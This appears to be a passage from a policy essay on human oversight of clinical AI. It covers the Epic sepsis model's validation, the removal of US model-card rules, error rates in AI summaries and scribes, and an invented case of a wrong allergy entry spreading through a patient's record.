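The strongest evidence is for targeted review, which concentrates human attention where it is most likely to help. MASAI did this by sending only the riskiest mammograms to two radiologists. In a German study of 463,094 women, led by Nora Eisemann and published in 2025, the radiologist read the mammogram first. The software interrupted only if the radiologist had judged a scan normal but the software rated it very suspicious. It did so 3,959 times. The radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of those cases, and doctors eventually diagnosed 204 cancers, or one for about every 19 interruptions. A second radiologist would have caught some of these cancers anyway.

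Targeting works because reviewers can spend more time on doubtful cases and have fewer correct outputs to change by mistake. Suppose the software flags 200 of its 1,000 cases as doubtful, and these include 35 of its 50 errors. Reviewers who had 2 minutes for each of the 1,000 cases now have 10 minutes for each of the 200. If the extra time raises the share of errors they correct from 40% to 60%, they fix 21. At the same 5% rate, they wrongly change only about 8 of the 165 correct outputs. The total falls from 50 errors to 37, with no extra review time.

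The weakness of targeted review is that no human will see the 15 errors in the other 800 cases. If the software is confidently wrong about one group of patients, as the pneumonia model was about people with asthma, targeted review will miss those patients. A hospital therefore also needs to check a random sample of the confident cases.

### After the software goes live

Few hospitals seem to collect the data needed to answer these questions. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports a survey in which about a quarter of US hospitals were using AI imaging tools in 2022 but did little comprehensive piloting or monitoring. Practice may have improved since then.

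*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a review of 12 studies of clinical AI found none that described a formal mechanism for ongoing oversight by clinicians after deployment, although nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing. The article doesn't name the review, so readers can't check how the 12 studies were chosen or what counted as a formal mechanism. The title also overstates the finding, because a study may fail to report a mechanism that exists, and doctors may check every output even if no committee monitors the software. At most, the finding suggests that researchers who publish such projects rarely describe oversight after deployment, which is still a reason for regulators to ask about it.

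Monitoring should cover the reviewers as well as the software. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, lists how often people override outputs as one of the things to track. But to estimate *c* and *w*, a hospital also has to find out which overrides were right. Every few months, it could take 200 reviewed cases and ask two other specialists for the correct answer without showing them the software's output or the reviewer's decision. With an error rate of 5%, those 200 cases would contain only about 10 software errors, so the hospital would need several rounds, or some planted errors, to estimate reliably how many its reviewers catch.

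Even good figures on errors wouldn't show whether patients do better. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorized by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions. The search covered one trial registry and one database of publications, so it probably missed some trials. But London demands evidence from patients rather than explanations or signatures, and that would be normal practice only if the search had missed hundreds of trials.

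## What do these rules mean for AI that reads and writes clinical records?

Most experiments on AI advice give clinicians written cases whose facts are correct, but hospital records contain mistakes, and software now writes part of those records. A doctor may get bad advice from a well-tested program because a different program put an error in the patient's record three months earlier.

Software can predict a patient's risk from a clinical record, summarise the record, draft new notes for it, and act on it by placing orders, making referrals or sending messages. One product may do all four, but lawmakers treat them differently, and a clinician needs different information to check each one.

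| Function | Rules that matter most | What a useful explanation contains |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting risk | Medical device law; in the US, also a duty to disclose facts about the model, which ends in December 2026 | The main inputs and when staff recorded them, how the maker defined the outcome, accuracy at this hospital, missing data |
| Summarising | General duties to keep accurate records; device law if the summary guides diagnosis or treatment | The source, author and date of each statement, disagreements between sources, and a list of the documents the software read |
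| Drafting notes | A clinician's duty to check and sign; privacy rules on recording patients | The patient's words behind each statement, and a mark on anything the software heard unclearly |
| Acting | Laws that reserve decisions for licensed people; limits on automated decisions | The proposed action, the facts it depends on, who approved it and how to undo it |

A maker can influence which rules apply by how it describes its product. In the EU, software that only stores or transmits a record isn't a medical device, and an AI scribe sold as a typing aid may avoid the AI Act's high-risk duties for the same reason. But the scribe's notes may be used as input to a risk model that has to meet those duties.

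### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic sells record software to a large share of American hospitals, and the software included an optional tool for predicting sepsis. Every 15 minutes, the tool used the data in each inpatient's record to calculate a score, and it alerted staff if the score passed a limit the hospital had chosen. The model was a form of logistic regression, but Epic treated the details as proprietary, so outsiders couldn't see how it calculated the scores.

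In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model, a test by people other than the maker on patients from elsewhere. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the 38,455 hospital stays they studied. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported figures between 0.76 and 0.83 in its own documents.

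At the alert threshold the researchers examined, a hospital with 1,000 stays would get about 181 alerts. Around 22 would be for patients who developed sepsis and 159 for patients who didn't, while another 44 patients would develop sepsis without triggering an alert. Fewer than 22 patients would benefit from the alerts, because doctors had often started treatment in time anyway. Only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis in the study both triggered an alert and had not received timely antibiotics, or about 5 patients in every 1,000 stays.

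Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. The two sides disagreed partly about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but objected that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone. Staff assign these codes for payment, and the codes are a poor guide to when a patient became ill. A model can score well at predicting which patients will later have a sepsis code on their bill and still warn the doctor too late to be useful.

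Hospitals could have found this out earlier, but they had little reason to look. The tool came with software they already used, the maker had supplied good accuracy figures, and no regulator required a local test. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the Michigan researchers similarly linked the tool's use in hundreds of hospitals to its easy integration with the record and to loose federal regulation. To repeat their test, a hospital would have needed its own definition of sepsis, a year of stored scores, and someone with time to compare them.

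In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found a further problem, with timing, when they tested the model on about 77,000 hospitalised adults. When they counted scores from the whole stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. That fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The model seems to have learned partly from what doctors did once they suspected sepsis, much as the pneumonia models learned from the intensive care that asthma patients received.

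Epic changed the model in 2022. According to the health news site STAT, it adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before use. These changes address the main criticisms. But local training means two hospitals with "version 2" may have different models, so a good result at one is weak evidence for the other. Independent tests of the first version are still much easier to find than tests of the second.

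Some hospitals got better results even from the original. At Prisma Health in South Carolina, Cull, Brevetta and colleagues (2023) found that, as a screening tool, it detected 86% of sepsis cases, and that fewer patients died after the alerts began. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospital may explain some of the improvement. A randomised study in an Ohio emergency department, led by Yasir Tarabichi, provides stronger evidence. The alert went to a pharmacist as well as the doctors, and patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0. An inaccurate alert can evidently help if someone is responsible for following it up.

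A list of the factors behind a score would not have revealed the model's weakness, since a high pulse and an antibiotic order both look like sensible reasons to suspect sepsis. A nurse could do more with an alert like this one (the patient and the figures are invented):

*Score 7, up from 3 at 14:00. Pulse 124, blood pressure 94/52, no lactate result. At this hospital, 12 in 100 alerts are sepsis, and two-thirds of sepsis cases trigger no alert.*

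### The short life of the American model card

The US tried to require makers to disclose this kind of information. ONC (2024), the federal office that runs certification of record software, published the HTI-1 rule in January 2024. From January 2025, certified software that supplied a predictive tool had to show its users 31 "source attributes", a list often called a model card. The list covered who built and funded the tool, its intended use and known risks, the data it learned from, how the maker validated it, and how it would be monitored. Makers also had to manage the tool's risks.

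Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, and 96% of them had it in 2021. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the rule applied to any technology that learns relationships from training or example data to support decisions, whatever the level of risk. It covered even a simple regression, and it didn't depend on whether a clinician could check the tool's reasons, which matters to the FDA.

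If the rule had existed ten years earlier, a careful hospital might have noticed that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, or that nobody outside the company had validated the model. The card would not have included the AUC of 0.63, because nobody had measured it, but a blank entry for "external validation" would have been a good reason to measure it.

In December 2025, ONC proposed abolishing the cards and the risk management duty as part of a deregulatory rule called HTI-5, which it finalised on 26 October 2026. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revises seven. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) confirms that it removes the source attributes and the risk management duty. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026.

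ONC set out its reasons in the proposal, which appeared in the Federal Register (2025):

- Software makers reported that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the cards during care.
- ONC knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute.
- It had predicted that better-informed hospitals would choose better models and save up to $3 billion over ten years on sepsis alone, and it saw no sign of this happening.
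- Makers of certified software had to comply, while other technology companies selling similar tools did not.
- Makers found the duty costly and thought it discouraged innovation.

The proposal also cited President Trump's order to review rules that might hold back American AI. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health record software, was pleased that the final rule adopted several of its recommendations.

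Most people who commented on the cards opposed removing them, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Some pointed out that the main readers had always been the hospital committees that buy software and check its safety, not doctors at the bedside. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the card to a nutrition label and argued that facts such as the make-up of the training data can show whether a tool is likely to give biased or incorrect results.

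ONC is probably right that a doctor on a night shift doesn't read 31 facts about a sepsis score. Its evidence that nobody else reads them is weaker. The cards had existed for less than a year when ONC published the proposal, and a hospital committee that rejects a tool after reading its card has no reason to announce it. The objection about unequal treatment is fair, but it is equally a reason to extend the duty to other companies, which ONC acknowledged it didn't have the power to do.

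The estimated $1.55 billion in savings covers all of HTI-5, not just ending the cards. Hospitals that still want the information will have to require it in their contracts. A large university hospital can probably get it, but a 25-bed rural hospital may have to accept whatever the supplier offers. The FDA reviews some predictive tools as devices, but Nonalgorithmic notes that many tools in record software fall outside that review. For those tools, a federal rule against discrimination is now the main national safeguard.

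### Summaries of the record

A patient with a long illness may have thousands of pages of notes, and a doctor with ten minutes can't read them. A summary with some faults is still useful, because without one, often nobody would read most of the record.

Christopher Williams and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarise 100 emergency department visits and asked physicians to check the summaries for errors. Only 33% were free of errors. Just 10% contained inaccuracies in the strict sense, but 42% included information the record didn't support and 47% left out clinically relevant details. GPT-4 was two years old by then, and better models probably make fewer mistakes.

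In another study that year, by a team that again included Williams, reviewers read two summaries of each of 100 hospital stays, one by a physician and one by a language model. The model's summaries averaged 2.91 errors and the physicians' averaged 1.82, although the reviewers rated their overall quality as similar. Because physicians' summaries contain errors too, a hospital should compare its software with what its staff actually write, and count the serious errors separately.

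The best remedy for unsupported statements is to link each sentence to its source. Philip Chung and colleagues (2025) went further with VeriFact, a program that breaks generated text into single claims and checks each one against the patient's record. Its results matched clinicians' judgments about as often as clinicians agreed with one another. Neither VeriFact nor a source link can catch a mistake in the record itself.

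Omissions are easier to notice if the summary must always include headings for facts that are dangerous to miss, such as allergies, blood thinners and unfinished tests, with "not found" under any heading for which the AI finds nothing. The summary should also list what the AI read, for example "Read 212 of 240 documents; 28 scanned letters unreadable", so that a doctor can see where an omission might be.

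### Ambient scribes and the doctor's signature

An ambient scribe transcribes a consultation, and a language model turns the transcript into a note. Either step can introduce errors. Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2024) found that Whisper, a widely used speech program, added whole phrases that no one had said in about 1% of the recordings they tested. This happened more often for people with a language disorder, whose speech contains longer pauses.

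Elham Asgari and colleagues (2025) measured errors in the second step. Clinicians checked 450 notes that a language model had written from consultation transcripts. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained invented content, and the notes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. The clinicians classed 84 of the invented sentences as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. That is almost one for every five notes, or roughly five a day for a doctor who sees 25 patients a day. The notes also had 286 major omissions.

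Those are averages over 18 versions of the system, some much worse than others. The best versions made fewer major errors than human note-takers reportedly do. Some of the researchers worked for Tortus, a company that sells a scribe. Still, the study shows how much the error rate can depend on instructions that the hospital never sees and that the supplier could change overnight.

In a randomised trial with 238 physicians, Paul Lukac and colleagues (2025) found that one of two AI scribes cut the time doctors spent on notes by about 10%, while the other made no clear difference. The physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", and the trial recorded one mild safety incident. A saving that small leaves little time for checking. If a doctor saw 25 patients a day and spent 90 extra seconds comparing each draft with what was said, the checking would take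 about 38 minutes a day.

A study of a similar task suggests that doctors only skim many AI drafts. Joshua Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to answer patients' messages using AI drafts, and planted errors in four of the 18 drafts. Most of the physicians missed each error, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. A doctor who signs a scribe's note has the advantage of having been at the visit, but this helps less if the doctor signs many notes together at the end of the day.

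NHS England issued guidance on AI scribes in April 2025. It distinguishes software that only transcribes speech from software that uses generative AI to summarise it. Summarising software will probably count as a medical device, and if so it must be registered in at least class I, the lowest class. The hospital must assess clinical safety and data protection before using the software, and the clinician must review and approve the output before anyone acts on it. NHS England also warned that an organisation may be liable if it uses a product that doesn't comply. Makers can certify most class I devices themselves, so much of the protection depends on the hospital's assessment and the clinician's review.

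Texas has written a similar duty into law. SB 1188, in force since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations based on the patient's record. They must review all records created with AI in a way that meets the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records, and tell patients that they use AI. Penalties run from $5,000 for a negligent violation to $250,000 for a knowing one committed for financial gain.

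The duty to review is a condition for diagnostic use, so it is unclear whether it covers a scribe that only writes down what people said. It much more clearly covers a scribe that adds "likely migraine" to the note. Texas doctors have separate professional duties to keep accurate records, but the new statute may not clearly apply when a wrongly transcribed allergy harms a patient. Neither Texas nor NHS England sets a minimum time for review.

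### Software that acts on the record

The rules are strictest for software that writes orders or referrals, because these take effect by themselves, while a wrong summary does no harm until somebody relies on it. Many places allow only licensed people to prescribe, and European data protection law restricts software that makes significant decisions alone. Appointment reminders don't raise this problem, but software that cancels a referral because the record seems to show the patient has recovered may well need an exception under that law.

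Before approving an action, the clinician needs to see what will happen and which facts would change the decision. Suppose the software has prepared 12 orders after a consultation, with one button to approve them all. Eleven are routine blood tests, and the twelfth stops a blood thinner. A better design would let the clinician approve the blood tests together but require a separate decision on the blood thinner, showing the date and author of the note that justifies stopping it.

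Human reviewers may overturn much of what such software proposes. Nonalgorithmic describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained about WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments before payment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after human review, so the reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. Some of those may have been unclear cases that the AI was meant to pass to a reviewer. But the suppliers earn part of their fee from savings on refused care, and without the records, outsiders could not have seen how much the reviewers changed the outcomes.

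### Why a small error becomes a later decision's input

Doctors have always made mistakes in notes, and record software has long made those mistakes easy to copy. Jackson Steinkamp and colleagues (2022) examined 104 million notes from one American health system and found that 50% of the text duplicated earlier text about the same patient. A doctor who finds the same statement in six notes may take the repetition as strong evidence that the statement is true, even if one person wrote it and five others pasted it.

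Software that reads the whole record makes old errors easier to find and repeat. Suppose a scribe makes one serious error in every 100 notes, and doctors correct 60% of these errors before signing. That leaves 4 errors in every 1,000 signed notes. If a patient has 30 such notes and the errors are independent, the record has about an 11% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.996³⁰). A summary program reads all 30 notes, while a hurried doctor might read only the last two.

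An error also has more effect when it moves from prose into a coded field. A sentence about an allergy does nothing until someone reads it, but an entry in the allergy list can automatically block a drug. Even a false entry that looks cautious can do harm. Most people with a recorded penicillin allergy turn out not to be allergic when tested. Kimberly Blumenthal and colleagues (2018) compared British adults with a recorded penicillin allergy to similar adults without one. Those with a recorded allergy were 69% more likely to develop MRSA, a resistant infection, and 26% more likely to get a serious bowel infection, partly because doctors gave them other antibiotics.

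### One wrong allergy

Ruth, an invented patient aged 68, sees a new family doctor in March about her knee. When the doctor asks about allergies, she answers, "My son comes up in a rash with penicillin. I'm fine with it, but trimethoprim put me in hospital." The AI scribe drafts "Allergies: penicillin (rash)". The doctor signs the note that evening with 24 others, and the software copies the allergy into Ruth's coded list.

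In April a hospital prepares her for a knee operation. Its summary reads "Penicillin allergy. No other known drug allergies." The program added the second sentence because it found no other allergy entry. A hospital letter from 2016 describes her reaction to trimethoprim, but the letter is a scan that the program couldn't read.

In May Ruth has a urinary infection and calls an out-of-hours service. Its prescribing tool suggests trimethoprim and gives two reasons: her kidneys are too weak for one alternative, and another is a type of penicillin. Both reasons are faithful, because they determined the suggestion, and both match the record. The doctor on duty agrees. Ruth takes two tablets and ends up in intensive care.

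| Safeguard | At the scribe's draft | At the summary | At the prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source links | Catch the error if the doctor opens Ruth's words | Miss it if they stop at the signed note | Miss it for the same reason |
| Version log | Shows that the entry is new and came from an AI draft | Shows that it rests on a single note | Helps staff find every copy after a correction |
| Ruth's right to correct her record | Works if she reads the note | Works if she sees the summary | Too late unless the correction has reached the tool |
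| Human review | Works if the doctor remembers the conversation | Likely to fail if the reader has only the record | Works if someone asks Ruth |

Source links are most useful at the start, when they lead to what Ruth said. After the doctor has signed, a link from the summary leads to a note that lists penicillin, so the check passes even though the fact is false. Links from later documents should therefore lead back to the transcript for as long as it exists. A list of unread documents would also have led the hospital to the 2016 letter.

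A version log helps catch errors only if somebody uses it, but software can use it to prompt the doctor to check an entry. For example, it could block an allergy in an AI draft from being copied into the coded list until the doctor had confirmed that line separately. This would add a few seconds to the minority of consultations in which an allergy changes.

Patients are good at finding this kind of error. Sigall Bell and colleagues (2020) surveyed 22,889 American patients who had read their notes, and about one in five reported a mistake. Ruth would need to see hers quickly. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reports that a new American rule cuts the deadline for giving patients access to their records from 30 days to 15. But a hospital has 60 days to act on a correction request, and may refuse if it believes the record is accurate. European patients also have the right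 to see and correct their data. In either place, the correction has to reach the hospital's summary and the out-of-hours service as well as the family doctor's note.

The easiest safeguard in May is to ask Ruth, "Have you ever reacted badly to a medicine?" The doctor on duty could study the tool's explanation for ten minutes and find nothing wrong, because the explanation and the record share the same mistake. Human review is much more likely to catch an inherited error if the reviewer has information that the software didn't use. It would work just as well for a pharmacist to ask the question when Ruth collects her tablets.

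### What an auditor would need

Ruth's family will want to know who made the mistake. The signed note doesn't show whether the scribe misunderstood her, the doctor typed the wrong drug, or she misspoke. To find out, an investigator would need:

- the recording or transcript of the March consultation;
- the scribe's first draft, with the version of the software and the instructions it was running on;
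- the doctor's edits, and the times of opening and signing the note;
- every later entry that copied the allergy, with its source;
- the April summary exactly as staff saw it, and the list of documents the program read;
- the prescribing tool's version, inputs, suggestion and warnings, and who approved the prescription.

The out-of-hours service may have most of the last item but none of the others. Three organisations and at least three suppliers hold parts of this history, and their system clocks and patient numbers may not match. If the scribe's supplier has updated its model since March, rerunning the scribe on the same transcript could produce an error-free note.

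Ordinary access logs cover only some of this. They show who opened a record and when, which helps against snooping, but they don't normally keep a draft that the doctor overwrote. The HTI-5 proposal would have removed all the privacy and security certification criteria, including those for tamper-resistant logs, audit reports and amendments to records. The final rule kept the foundational privacy and security requirements, according to Pennic. In the EU, the 2025 European Health Data Space regulation will require record systems to include a standard logging component and let patients see who has accessed their data, mostly from 2029.

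The recording is the most useful evidence and also the most intrusive. It may contain Ruth's remarks about her marriage, her son's health and her last doctor, so hospitals have good privacy reasons to delete it soon after the doctor signs the note. But if they delete it that night, nobody can check the note against what she said. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the audio until Ruth has had a few weeks to read the note, then store only the few lines of transcript that support each allergy, drug and diagnosis.
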